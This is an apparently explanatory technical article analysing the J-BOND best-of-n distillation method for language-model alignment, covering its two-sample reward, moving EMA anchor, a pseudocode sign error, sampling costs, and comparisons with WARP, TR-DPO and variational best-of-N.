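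$$-a\left(1-\tfrac12\right)^2 = \ln\tfrac12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = 4\ln 2 = \ln 16 \approx 2.77.$$

Matching the two at the median is natural, but a developer could instead match their averages over all of the anchor's responses. The average of (1 − q)² is 1/3 and the average of ln q is −1, so the penalty would be −3 instead of −2.77. The choice between these rules seems to make little difference.

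The shape of the reward matters more than its exact size. Sessa and colleagues penalise only a loss to both anchor samples so that the expected reward, like the log quantile, rises faster at low quantiles than at high ones. Moving from the 10th to the 25th percentile raises the expected reward by 0.69, while moving from the 75th to the 90th raises it by 0.15.

### How close this comes to best-of-2

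An idealised calculation can test how much the simple reward distorts the target. Suppose the anchor stays still, rewards are continuous, the policy can represent any distribution, and training uses the backward term alone until it converges. The policy then maximises the expected reward minus the KL from the anchor, and the solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{anchor}}(y)\cdot 16^{-(1-q)^2}.$$

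Exact best-of-2 would multiply the anchor's probabilities by 2q. The table compares this multiplier with J-BOND's at several quantiles q, after rescaling J-BOND's multipliers so that the probabilities sum to 1.

| Quantile q | Expected J-BOND reward | Log quantile | J-BOND multiplier | Best-of-2 multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.72 | −4.61 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | −2.25 | −2.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
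| 0.25 | −1.56 | −1.39 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.29 | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | −0.03 | −0.11 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 | 2.00 |

The resulting policy is surprisingly close to exact best-of-2 for a reward with only two values. Its average quantile, which is also its win rate against the anchor, is 0.676, compared with 0.667 for best-of-2. Its KL from the anchor is 0.209 nats, compared with 0.193. By both measures, the two-valued reward selects slightly more strongly than best-of-2. Best-of-n would need an n of about 2.09 to reach the same win rate.

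J-BOND is weakest at suppressing the very worst responses. The best-of-2 multiplier falls to zero for these responses, but the J-BOND multiplier never falls below 0.12, because the penalty can't exceed ln 16. The worst 1% of the anchor's responses therefore keep about 0.12% of the probability, compared with 0.01% under best-of-2. This hardly matters if those responses are merely dull notes, but it matters more if the reward model ranks something rare and harmful at the bottom, since the policy would produce it about twelve times as often as best-of-2 would.

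Repeating the update reduces this problem. If the same idealised update ran five times, with the anchor replaced each time, the worst response's probability would fall to about 1/41,000 of its original value. The imitation term should also help because it trains on true best-of-2 winners, but it lowers the probability of bad responses only indirectly, by raising the probability of other responses.

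The calculation gives the result of perfect training, but real training is noisy. A median response receives a reward of −2.77 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its reward has a mean of −0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.20. A single comparison therefore gives little information about a response, and J-BOND relies on averaging over many prompts and steps.

### The extra KL term and its sign

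J-BOND can also hold the policy closer to the anchor with an additional penalty, whose weight is γ. The full objective, Equation 19 in the paper, is to minimise

$$J_\beta\left(\pi\,\|\,\text{best-of-2 of }\pi_{\text{anchor}}\right) + \gamma\cdot\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}), \qquad \gamma \ge 0.$$

The backward term already contains a KL penalty, so the policy is restrained even when γ = 0. Sessa and colleagues added the extra term to make the updates more stable.

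Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the gradient of such a penalty:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\right].$$

Minimising the KL means moving against this gradient. If the policy is more likely than the anchor to write a certain note, the extra term should make that note less likely.

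The published pseudocode has a sign error in the extra KL term. Followed literally, it pushes the policy *away* from the anchor, which contradicts Equation 19. The 2025 conference version adds up the gradients for imitation, reward and extra KL, then multiplies the sum by −1 to get the gradient that the optimizer descends. This is correct for imitation and reward, which should raise log-probabilities in proportion to their weights, but the extra KL gradient is added to the sum when it should be subtracted. The July 2024 version by Sessa and colleagues makes the same error, with a minus sign inside each gradient instead of in front of the sum.

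The correct direction of movement for one prompt, before averaging over the batch, is

$$(1-\beta)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y_{\text{win}}) + \beta\,(R-B)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y) - \gamma\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y),$$

where y_win is the better anchor response, R is the return and B is the baseline. The minus sign before γ holds the policy near the anchor.

In the thank-you example with γ = 1, the extra term should lower the weight on the 2.4 note from 0.30 to zero, but with the printed sign it would raise the weight to 0.60. This error would be serious in a real run because the printed term counteracts the KL penalty already in the return. At β = 0.5, setting γ to 0.5 would cancel that penalty, and any larger value would reward the policy for drifting.

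The mistake is probably confined to the pseudocode. In Sessa and colleagues' experiments, a larger γ slowed the policy's movement away from the reference, as it should with the correct sign. Anyone implementing J-BOND from the paper should still check this line.

Another way to get the term wrong is to add γ times the log ratio to the loss and differentiate it automatically. Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient is zero on average, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. In their small simulation, the KL grew over time as the parameters drifted. The code should instead treat the log ratio as a fixed number and multiply it by the gradient of the log-probability.

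### Settings and the choice of β

In their experiments on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, Sessa and colleagues used batches of 128 prompts, so each step involved 128 policy responses, 256 anchor responses and 384 scores. They used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 100 warm-up steps. They set β to 0.5, which gives imitation and the policy gradient equal weight.

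Among Gemma 7B training runs with β at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the even mixture (β = 0.5) gave the best trade-off between proxy reward and KL from the reference. All three mixtures gave a better trade-off than forward or backward KL alone.

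## The moving anchor and the speed of compounding

In iterative BOND, the anchor stays still for many steps and then jumps to the current policy. J-BOND moves the anchor a little after every training step:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}} \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{anchor}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{policy}}.$$

Here θ stands for a network's weights and η for the mixing rate, which lies between 0 and 1. The anchor is an *exponential moving average* (EMA) of the policy. Recent versions of the policy count most, and each older version's share shrinks by a factor of 1 − η at every step. The mixing rate therefore limits how fast selection can compound.

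### Why η = 0.02 roughly matches replacement every 50 steps

With η = 0.02, the newest policy makes up 2% of the anchor and the policy from 50 steps earlier makes up 0.7%. The reference policy's share falls from 100% to 36% after 50 steps, 13% after 100 and 0.004% after 500.

Sessa and colleagues describe this setting as roughly equivalent to replacing the anchor every 50 steps. The rule of thumb is k = 1/η, where k is the number of steps between replacements. After 1/η steps, newer weights make up about 64% of an EMA, while a replacement updates the whole anchor at once.

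The EMA anchor only loosely matches an anchor replaced every 50 steps. The weights in the EMA anchor are 49 steps old on average, while the periodically replaced anchor is 0 to 49 steps behind the policy, or 24.5 on average. An η of about 0.04 would give the EMA anchor the same average age. Whether the two anchors produce equal progress also depends on how quickly the policy learns.

### The ideal growth rate

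An upper estimate of the speed follows from three idealised assumptions: rewards are continuous, the policy always exactly matches the anchor's best-of-2 distribution, and averaging weights has the same effect as geometrically averaging the two distributions (averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling the result).

Suppose the anchor currently has effective n equal to m. Its distribution is then proportional to the reference probability times p^(m−1), where p is the quantile under the reference. The policy has effective n of 2m, so its exponent is 2m − 1. The geometric average has the exponent

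$$(1-\eta)(m-1) + \eta(2m-1) = (1+\eta)\,m - 1,$$

which is the exponent of a best-of-n policy with n = (1+η)m. Each step therefore multiplies the anchor's effective n by 1 + η. At η = 0.02 it doubles every 35 steps, and the policy stays a factor of two ahead:

| Steps | Anchor's effective n | Policy's effective n | Policy's KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.87 |
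| 100 | 7.2 | 14.5 | 1.74 |
| 200 | 52 | 105 | 3.66 |
| 500 | about 20,000 | about 40,000 | 9.59 |

The values in the KL column soon grow linearly, even though effective n grows exponentially. For large n, the KL of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, and ln n grows by ln(1+η) per step, or 0.0198 nats at η = 0.02.

Sessa and colleagues observed a stable, linear rise in KL when they trained Gemma 7B with η = 0.02. This fits the calculation but is weak evidence for it, because a random walk of the weights could also produce a linear rise. Over small distances, KL grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved, and a random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps.

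The extra KL penalty, with weight γ, slows the growth. If the policy minimises the backward KL plus this penalty exactly, its target is a geometric mixture of the anchor's best-of-2 and the anchor itself. The policy's effective n is then m(2+γ)/(1+γ), and the anchor's growth factor per step becomes

$$1 + \frac{\eta}{1+\gamma}.$$

With γ = 1, the anchor moves as if η were half as large.

### Does averaging weights average the distributions?

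The assumption about averaging has some support. In *WARP*, a related Google DeepMind method, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) assume that a network's predictions change roughly linearly with its weights during fine-tuning. If this holds for the raw scores that a language model turns into next-token probabilities, averaging weights gives a geometric average of those probabilities. Ramé and colleagues instead apply the assumption to the probabilities themselves, which gives an ordinary average.

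Fortunately, the long-run growth rate is the same either way. Let F be the share of the anchor's responses at or below some quantile of the reference. Best-of-2 turns F into F², so an ordinary average turns it into

$$(1-\eta)F + \eta F^2.$$

Near the top of the ranking, where F is close to 1, the remaining share 1 − F grows by a factor of almost 1 + η per step. The best responses therefore gain probability at the rate calculated above, and the KL eventually rises with the same slope. Under an ordinary average, the probability of bad responses falls only to 1 − η times its previous value at each step, so the worst notes in the thank-you example would still have 36% of their original probability in the anchor after 50 steps.

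Neither kind of average is exact for a neural network. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) points out that networks with very different weights can compute similar functions, because reordering the hidden units doesn't change the output. Averaging weights may therefore work only when the networks have similar weights. An EMA of one training run is a favourable case because it mostly combines policies a few dozen steps apart.

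### Why real training lags behind

The assumption that the policy always matches the anchor's best-of-2 distribution is much less realistic. The policy and anchor are identical when training starts, so the anchor can't move until the policy does. Each step changes the policy only slightly and noisily, and the first steps are even smaller while the learning rate warms up.

A simple extension of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each training step closes a fraction ρ of the gap between the policy's effective n and its target:

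$$n_{\text{policy}} \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,n_{\text{policy}} + 2\rho\,n_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad n_{\text{anchor}} \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,n_{\text{anchor}} + \eta\,n_{\text{policy}}.$$

With ρ = 1, this is the ideal case. The table compares it with ρ = 0.02, an invented value, by the number of steps that effective n takes to double once growth has settled:

| η | Steps to double, ideal policy | Steps to double, policy closes 2% of the gap per step |
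|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70 | 123 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 83 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 56 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 46 |

At η = 0.02, the slower policy's anchor reaches an effective n of about 56 after 500 steps, compared with 20,000 in the ideal case. Raising η also helps less and less. A tenfold increase makes growth almost ten times faster in the ideal case but less than three times faster with the slower policy, because the policy's learning speed still limits an anchor that follows it closely.

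Both models leave out noise, imitation errors and the crude two-valued reward, so effective n can't be reliably inferred from the step count. The calculation is more useful for identifying which setting is limiting a run's progress.

### What the Gemma experiments found

Sessa and colleagues tested the anchor in three sets of runs. The first, on Gemma 7B with γ = 0, compared an EMA anchor at η = 0.02 with an anchor replaced every 50 steps. Reward rose along the same curve in both runs, but KL from the reference rose significantly less with the EMA anchor.

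A lagging policy would produce these equal rewards. In the ideal model, 50 steps multiply the anchor's effective n by 2.7 with the EMA and by 2 with replacement. If the policy closes 6% of the gap per step, the factors are 1.93 and 1.95, and at 2% they are 1.52 and 1.64. The 50-step rule of thumb therefore works quite well for a policy that learns at a realistic pace, but it fails for an ideal one.

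The second set varied η on Gemma 2B, again with γ = 0. The reward rose faster with larger values of η (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), as both versions of the model predict. The published comparison plots reward against training steps, without KL, so we can't tell from it whether a faster anchor also wastes more KL. Elsewhere in the paper, Sessa and colleagues warn that moving the anchor too slowly limits optimization and moving it too fast harms stability.

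The third set of experiments kept η at 0.05 on Gemma 2B and tried γ = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. A larger γ slowed the policy down and improved the trade-off between reward and KL. The slowdown is expected, since in the ideal model with backward KL alone, effective n doubles every 14 steps at γ = 0, every 21 at 0.5, every 28 at 1 and every 42 at 2. These figures are only a rough guide, because the runs presumably used the paper's usual β of 0.5.

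### Why a slower policy might spend less KL

The better trade-offs between reward and KL must come from something the ideal model leaves out. In that model, every run passes through the same sequence of best-of-n policies, so neither γ nor the type of anchor changes the KL at which the policy reaches a given reward.

Noise is one possible explanation. Part of each weight update reflects the particular prompts and samples in the batch, and this part can add KL without adding reward. Copying the policy into the anchor puts all of its current noise into the new target, whereas an EMA step with η = 0.02 takes in only 2% of it. If the noise were independent from step to step, the EMA would have about 1% of the noise variance of a single copy. Real noise persists across steps, so the reduction must be smaller. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) gives indirect support from simulated control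 tasks such as walking, where averaging weights significantly reduced swings in reward in every set-up tested and never hurt performance.

Another candidate is that the KL penalty steers the policy towards changes that cost little KL. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, analysed how far a policy runs ahead of its EMA anchor when gradients change slowly. Some directions in weight space alter the policy's outputs a great deal, and others hardly at all. Let λ be the sensitivity of one such direction, ℓ the learning rate, g the push from the reward and w the total weight on KL from the anchor. Their equations imply that the policy eventually moves along that direction at the speed

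$$\ell g \cdot \frac{\eta}{\eta + \ell w \lambda}.$$

A larger w therefore slows movement mainly in sensitive directions, where movement increases the KL most. Ignoring the imitation term, J-BOND's w is β + γ, so raising γ from 0 to 2 at β = 0.5 raises w from 0.5 to 2.5. With η = 0.05 and two hypothetical directions whose ℓλ values are 0.1 and 0.001, this increase cuts the speed by two thirds in the first direction and by only 4% in the second. If both directions raise the reward, the policy with the larger γ gets a larger share of its reward from the second.

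The same mechanism could help explain the first ablation. If the policy moves at the same speed in both cases, an EMA anchor with η = 0.02 is on average twice as far behind it as an anchor replaced every 50 steps, so its pull is stronger on average. The EMA anchor's pull also never drops to zero, as the other anchor's does after each replacement. However, the analysis assumes plain gradient steps, and J-BOND uses Adam, which rescales them.

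Comparing two runs could help separate the explanations. In the ideal model, a run with η = 0.05 and γ = 1 compounds as fast as one with η = 0.025 and γ = 0. If the two runs had equally good trade-offs, a slower anchor would be enough to explain the benefit. If the run with γ = 1 did better, the penalty itself would be helping. Sessa and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Estimating effective n from a real run

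A developer can estimate effective n in two ways. The first uses the KL from the reference, so the developer has to keep a copy of the reference during training. Setting the measured value equal to the best-of-n formula gives

$$\ln n + \frac1n = \mathrm{KL} + 1, \qquad\text{so for large } n,\quad n \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}+1}.$$

The second uses the win rate w against fresh responses from the reference, as judged by the training reward model. Since best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1),

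$$n = \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

Suppose a policy has a KL of 2.50 nats and a win rate of 90%. The KL corresponds to an effective n of 32, but the win rate corresponds to an effective n of only 9. Best-of-9 has a KL of 1.31 nats, so about 1.2 nats of the policy's KL come from changes that didn't help it win. For example, the policy might begin every thank-you note with the same greeting, which neither raises nor lowers the reward.

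Uneven progress across prompts can produce the same kind of gap. If half the prompts are still at n = 1 and the other half have reached n = 1,000, the average win rate gives an estimate of n = 3 and the average KL gives n = 51, even though no KL is wasted on any prompt. The developer should therefore compare the two estimates prompt by prompt where possible. On prompts with only a few possible answers, neither formula is reliable.

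A large gap in the other direction is more suspicious. Best-of-n reaches a given win rate with close to the smallest possible KL, so a policy can't do much better. If the win rate corresponds to n = 32 and the KL to n = 9, the likely cause is a measurement error, such as computing the two figures on different prompts.

The win rate is also hard to use once it nears its maximum. At n = 32, a policy loses about 15 of 500 comparisons, but chance could make that 11 or 19, which would give estimates of 44 or 25. The developer can avoid this problem by comparing the policy with an earlier checkpoint. Best-of-n beats best-of-m with probability n/(n+m), so a policy that beats a checkpoint 80% of the time has four times the checkpoint's effective n. Multiplying these ratios along the run gives the total increase in effective n, although their errors multiply too.

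These estimates would be the most direct test of compounding on Gemma. Sessa and colleagues plot average reward and KL for their ablations, but converting average reward into effective n requires knowing how the reference's scores are distributed.

### Moving references in other methods

Other methods also use a moving reference, but most use it only in a penalty that keeps the policy close to it, and rely on a reward or preference data to improve the policy. J-BOND uses its anchor for both purposes, because the anchor also generates the responses that the policy learns from.

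WARP uses an EMA anchor in ordinary reinforcement learning. Ramé and colleagues compared it with a fixed anchor by training Gemma 7B with a reward model and a KL penalty. With the fixed anchor, the reward leveled off at about −0.62 for a penalty weight of 0.1 and at about −0.46 for a weight of 0.01. With no penalty, the reward rose very fast, but KL reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps. The EMA anchor with a weight of 0.1 gave a better trade-off between reward and KL overall, although the fixed anchor with a weight of 0.01 matched it at low KL.

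The speed formula above explains why training with fixed anchors levelled off. When η is zero, the final speed is zero because the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward. With any positive η, the anchor follows the policy, which can keep moving, so a moving anchor limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far.

WARP uses a separate step to reduce the distance from the starting policy. After training, it merges several policies and moves the result back towards the starting weights, typically keeping only 30% of the change. Ramé and colleagues found that this reduces KL proportionally more than reward. Another round of training then starts from the resulting model. Results improved over several rounds, though by less in later ones, and side-by-side ratings against other models stopped improving after the third.

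The same step could partly undo a J-BOND run that has gone too far, but a developer would have to measure how much, because the two kinds of averaging give very different results when the policy is far from the reference. If the step kept 30% of the change from the reference to a best-of-1,024 policy, geometric averaging would give a best-of-308 policy and lower the KL only from 5.93 to 4.73 nats. Ordinary averaging would lower the KL to below 1.8 nats and the win rate to about 65%.

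In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) updated the reference model during offline training, which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. One of their methods, TR-DPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. They tried a soft update at every step and a full replacement at fixed intervals.

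Models trained with a moving reference drifted further from the starting policy than those with a fixed reference, but they received higher quality scores at the same KL and began to deteriorate later. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with replacement. But in dialogue tests with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, soft updates won 35.0% of comparisons and plain DPO won 40.6%, with the rest tied. GPT-4 judged the answers in all these comparisons, so the scores may reflect its preferences as well as quality.

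The best settings in these experiments also show the limits of the k = 1/η rule. On the smaller Pythia model, a soft mixing rate of 0.6 and replacement every 512 steps both worked well, although under the rule a rate of 0.6 corresponds to replacement about every two steps.

Researchers have more recently used EMA anchors for reasoning and tool use. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, starting from GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Replacing GRPO's fixed reference with an EMA raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. Changing how the KL penalty was computed raised it further to 42.3%, so the moving anchor accounts for the smaller part of the total gain. On mathematics problems, their method with an EMA anchor also outperformed GRPO when the model had 16 attempts,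 which suggests that the accuracy gain didn't come only from making the model's answers less varied.

They also derived a stability condition, which requires the product ℓwλ to stay below 2 − η in the most sensitive direction. When the product is between 1 − η and 2 − η, the gap between policy and anchor swings back and forth but settles. Above 2 − η, the swings grow. A strong penalty can thus destabilise training if the learning rate is too high, which is a reason not to raise γ indefinitely.

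Zhang and Ba found that WARP's recipe reached only 10.6% on the search task, far below plain GRPO. They blame its KL penalty, which covers the whole response and so penalises each token for the divergence of every later token as well. They recommend a separate penalty for each token when responses are long and rewards are reliable. J-BOND's return also contains the log ratio of the whole response, which may be harmless for short chat answers but could become a problem with long chains of reasoning. The evidence is mixed, since Shah and colleagues got their best results on mathematics with the log ratio in the reward.

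The methods move their anchors at very different speeds:

| Method | Anchor update | Approximate time scale |
|---|---|---|
| J-BOND on Gemma 7B | 2% every step | 50 steps |
| WARP | 1% or 10% every step | 100 or 10 steps |
| TR-DPO on Pythia, soft | 60% every step | 2 steps |
| TR-DPO on Pythia, replacement | 100% every 512 steps | 512 steps |
| EMA Policy Gradient | 1% every 10 steps | 1,000 steps |

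No single speed seems to be best across tasks, and learning rates and batch sizes differ too much to compare speeds directly. A moving reference appears to help more generally. *EMAgnet* (2026), a paper on training game-playing agents against themselves, cites gains in performance and stability from EMA references in language-model training and standard reinforcement learning. J-BOND would compound slowly with the slower settings of Zhang and Ba. At one update of 1% every ten steps, even an ideal policy would need about 700 steps to double its effective n.

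## Sampling cost compared with distilling a large n directly

J-BOND's anchor moves slowly, so training takes many steps, and each step generates new responses. Distilling a large n directly avoids the repeated rounds but needs hundreds of responses for each training example. Which approach generates fewer responses overall depends mainly on how many steps each one needs and how often it can reuse its samples.

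### Responses per prompt

For each prompt in a batch, J-BOND generates three responses, one from the policy and two from the anchor. Imitating best-of-n directly takes n responses from the reference policy for every winner, plus one from the policy if training also uses the backward KL. Sessa and colleagues used 16 samples to estimate quantiles in their XSum tests, so each prompt took at least 17 responses.

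More anchor samples would also improve J-BOND's estimates, but Sessa and colleagues chose two because generating text one token at a time is the main bottleneck in this kind of training. Their baseline on Gemma, the standard reinforcement learning method REINFORCE, used two responses per prompt, so J-BOND generates 50% more.

### A budget for an effective n of 256

Eight perfect rounds of best-of-2 give an effective n of 256. With batches of 128 prompts, each J-BOND step takes 384 generations, while each step of imitating best-of-256 directly takes 32,768. The table gives idealised totals for assumed round lengths of 1,000 and 50 steps. Sessa and colleagues replaced the anchor every 1,000 steps on XSum and every 50 steps in one Gemma run.

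| Assumed steps per round | J-BOND, eight rounds | Direct, if it takes as many steps as one round | Direct, if it takes as many steps as eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15 million | 1.6 million | 13 million |
| 1,000 | 3.1 million | 33 million | 262 million |

J-BOND needs about 11 times fewer generations than direct distillation if the direct run takes as many steps as one J-BOND round, and 85 times fewer if it takes as many as all eight. The real figure is probably in between. Best-of-256 is 4.55 nats from the reference and best-of-2 only 0.19, so a policy should need more steps to learn best-of-256, but a direct run isn't delayed by a lagging anchor. Direct distillation would use fewer generations than J-BOND only if it finished in less than about 9% of the steps of a single round.

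Imperfect rounds reduce J-BOND's advantage. If each round multiplied effective n by 1.5 instead of 2, J-BOND would need about 14 rounds, and its advantage would fall from 11 times to 6. Direct distillation also needs fewer samples when n is small. If every distillation takes the same number of steps, best-of-8 needs 8 generations per prompt when distilled directly and 9 in three J-BOND rounds. At n = 16, direct distillation needs 16 and J-BOND needs 12, and the difference grows quickly as n increases.

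The comparison should also include training compute, because J-BOND performs more weight updates. Suppose training on one response takes as much arithmetic as generating three. J-BOND trains on two responses per prompt, the winner and the policy's own, so each step uses as much compute per prompt as 9 generations, or 72 over eight rounds. Direct imitation uses as much as 259, which is only 3.6 times as much if it takes as many steps as one round. J-BOND's advantage in running time is probably larger, since generation uses hardware less efficiently than training.

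Serving best-of-256 takes 255 more generations per question than serving a distilled policy. J-BOND uses 0.15 to 3.1 million generations in training, so distillation would save as many generations as it used after about 600 to 12,000 questions. It would take three times as many questions if we also count the compute for training updates.

### Drawing the reference samples once

Direct distillation doesn't need new samples at every step, although the table is calculated as if it did. Because the reference policy never changes, a developer can draw its responses once, store them with their scores and reuse them. Drawing 256 responses for each of 10,000 prompts takes 2.56 million generations, however long training lasts. That is slightly fewer than J-BOND needs with 1,000-step rounds, but far more than it needs with 50-step rounds. A developer who tries five learning rates can use the same samples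 for all five runs of direct distillation, while J-BOND has to generate new ones for each run because its anchor develops differently.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues at ETH Zürich store the scores of M reference responses for each prompt before training, then use them to estimate quantiles during training. The target n affects only the weight on the KL penalty, so raising n requires no additional samples. Once the scores are stored, training takes about as long as with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

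Amini and colleagues tested how many samples per prompt, M, are needed, using 5,000 movie-review prompts. With M = 32, sampling took 10 minutes on one GPU, and the trained policy remained competitive with policies trained on more samples. They also tested whether score distributions estimated from fewer samples differed from those estimated from 600. With 250 samples, the difference was not statistically significant for any prompt.

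This test result is encouraging for moderate n but weak evidence for large n. About 94% of prompts passed even with 5 samples, which suggests that the test misses substantial errors. Quantiles are also hardest to estimate for the best responses. A response from a perfect best-of-256 policy would outscore all 250 stored responses about half the time, so its estimated quantile would be exactly 1 and give no further guidance. The check on M = 32 used a target of only n = 10.

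Stored samples have other limits. Sessa and colleagues object that computing quantiles in advance is impractical with millions of prompts. Even at M = 32, a million prompts would take 32 million generations before training began, and a run that visits each prompt only once gets little benefit from storing the samples. A fixed reference also rarely produces the best responses, while a moving anchor produces them more often as it improves. After eight perfect rounds, a single draw from the anchor is as good as the best of 256 draws from the reference.

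As a compromise, Sessa and colleagues also trained a second language model to predict quantiles. It needed only one new reference sample per prompt and could generalize to similar prompts. On XSum with n = 8, it did about as well as estimates from 16 samples. A developer could reuse such a model if the reference stayed fixed, but would have to keep retraining it for a moving anchor.

### Cheaper candidates and fewer prompts

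Direct distillation would also need less compute if each candidate took less to generate. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a method that drops weak candidates before they are complete. On mathematics and reasoning problems, 20 candidates took about as much compute as 5 complete ones and improved performance by more than 2 points on several datasets. If the same fourfold saving held at n = 256, J-BOND's elevenfold advantage would shrink to less than threefold.

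It is unclear whether the saving would carry over to distillation. The method estimates early which candidate will be best, without a full reward-model comparison, so it may not keep the one the reward model would score highest. A policy trained on the candidates it keeps would then learn a different distribution from best-of-n.

A developer can also draw fewer samples by choosing prompts selectively. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) applies best-of-n distillation to a live voice system, where best-of-n itself is impractical because the system can't start speaking until every candidate is complete. The method scores the model's turns in real conversations and draws alternatives only for the lowest-scoring ones. It then trains on pairs of the best and worst candidates. J-BOND draws three responses for every prompt,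 including those the policy already handles well, so it might benefit from similar selection.

### Why two samples need a moving anchor

J-BOND's penalty for scoring below both anchor responses gives useful feedback while the policy and anchor are similar, but a policy much better than the anchor almost never receives it.

Suppose the policy has effective n relative to its anchor, meaning that one policy response is as good as the best of n anchor responses. Imagine n + 2 draws from the anchor, with n of them going to the policy and two serving as the comparison. The policy's best draw loses to both comparison draws only if those two are the highest of all. Every pair is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is

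$$\frac{2}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

| Policy's effective n relative to the anchor | Probability of the penalty | Penalties with 128 prompts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 43 per step |
| 2 | 1/6 | 21 per step |
| 8 | 0.022 | 3 per step |
| 64 | 0.0005 | one every 17 steps |
| 256 | 0.00003 | one every 259 steps |
| 512 | 0.000008 | one every 1,030 steps |

If the anchor stayed at the reference policy, the reward would provide less training signal as the policy improved. A policy that matched best-of-256 would receive a reward of zero for nearly every response, whether the response was slightly better or slightly worse than the policy's average. The imitation term wouldn't help either, because it would pull a stronger policy back towards best-of-2.

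J-BOND can manage with two samples because the moving anchor stays close to the policy, so the method only has to measure a small difference. If the policy always matched the anchor's best-of-2 exactly, a sixth of its responses would receive the penalty, however far both had moved from the reference. In the earlier model, where the policy closes 2% of the gap per step and η is 0.02, the policy settles at about 1.4 times the anchor's effective n, and about 24% of its responses receive the penalty.

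### The comparison with variational best-of-N

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with variational best-of-N on Gemma 7B, using targets of n = 4, 8, 64, 128 and 512. The final reward and KL of each variational run depended on the n chosen in advance. J-BOND kept improving steadily and reached a better trade-off between reward and KL. Sessa and colleagues attribute this to its repeated rounds and its use of both KL directions.

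However, they gave variational best-of-N the same two-sample reward as J-BOND because storing many scores per prompt was impractical in their set-up, so they didn't test the method as Amini and colleagues designed it. With that reward, the vanishing signal seriously handicaps variational best-of-N, because its reference stays fixed.

The substitution also changes the target. If training were perfect, the policy would be

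$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot 16^{-(n-1)(1-p)^2},$$

where p is the quantile of y under the reference. The exact best-of-n distribution has p^(n−1) in place of the last factor. Near the top of the ranking, the expected two-sample penalty shrinks with the square of the distance from the top, so it barely separates good responses from excellent ones. Measured by win rate, the nominal targets of 4, 8, 64, 128 and 512 would lead to policies with an effective n of about 4, 7, 22, 32 and 66. Someone who asked for best-of-512 would get roughly best-of-66, even with perfect training.

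This shortfall can't explain the worse trade-off by itself. Each of these policies would have a KL within about 0.05 nats of true best-of-n at the same win rate, so perfect training would stop early but stay close to the ideal curve. Noise is a more likely cause, because when penalties are rare, most updates contain little information about which responses are better, and the occasional penalty depends heavily on which prompt triggered it.

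A fairer test could have used the same two reference responses but set the reward to the negative of the fraction of them that outscored the policy's response. The average of this reward is p − 1, which is close to ln p near the top of the ranking. At n = 64, about 3% of responses would receive some penalty, 65 times as many as under J-BOND's rule. With perfect training, the resulting policy would also be close to best-of-n for large n.

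Sessa and colleagues also gave J-BOND a moving anchor and an imitation term, while the variational runs had neither. On the same Gemma task, J-BOND did worse with backward KL alone than with the mixtures, so some of its advantage probably comes from imitation. Comparing that backward-only run with variational best-of-N would have isolated the effect of the moving anchor. The published test supports choosing J-BOND when compute allows only two comparison samples, but it doesn't show that J-BOND beats variational best-of-N with a good stored estimate.

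The original results for variational best-of-N are quite strong. Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews and compared it with other fine-tuning methods over a range of settings. They then counted which runs lay on the Pareto front, where no other run had both a higher score and a lower KL:

| Method | Share of the front, win rate against KL | Share of the front, average reward against KL |
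|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN, which trains on best and worst responses | 4% | 7% |

Ordinary best-of-n sampling did better than all four. Amini and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the winners, with n from 10 to 600, and found that it moved the model too far from the reference for the reward gained. Direct imitation with forward KL alone may therefore be a poor choice even for a developer with enough compute to generate the samples.

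They also trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using n = 100 and 200 stored samples per prompt. They judged the summaries with a separate, larger reward model. Variational best-of-N clearly beat PPO when sampling had little randomness, and the two were comparable when it had more. J-BOND wasn't tested in either experiment, so these results don't show whether it is better than variational best-of-N.

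### WIND, a cheaper alternative to iterative BOND

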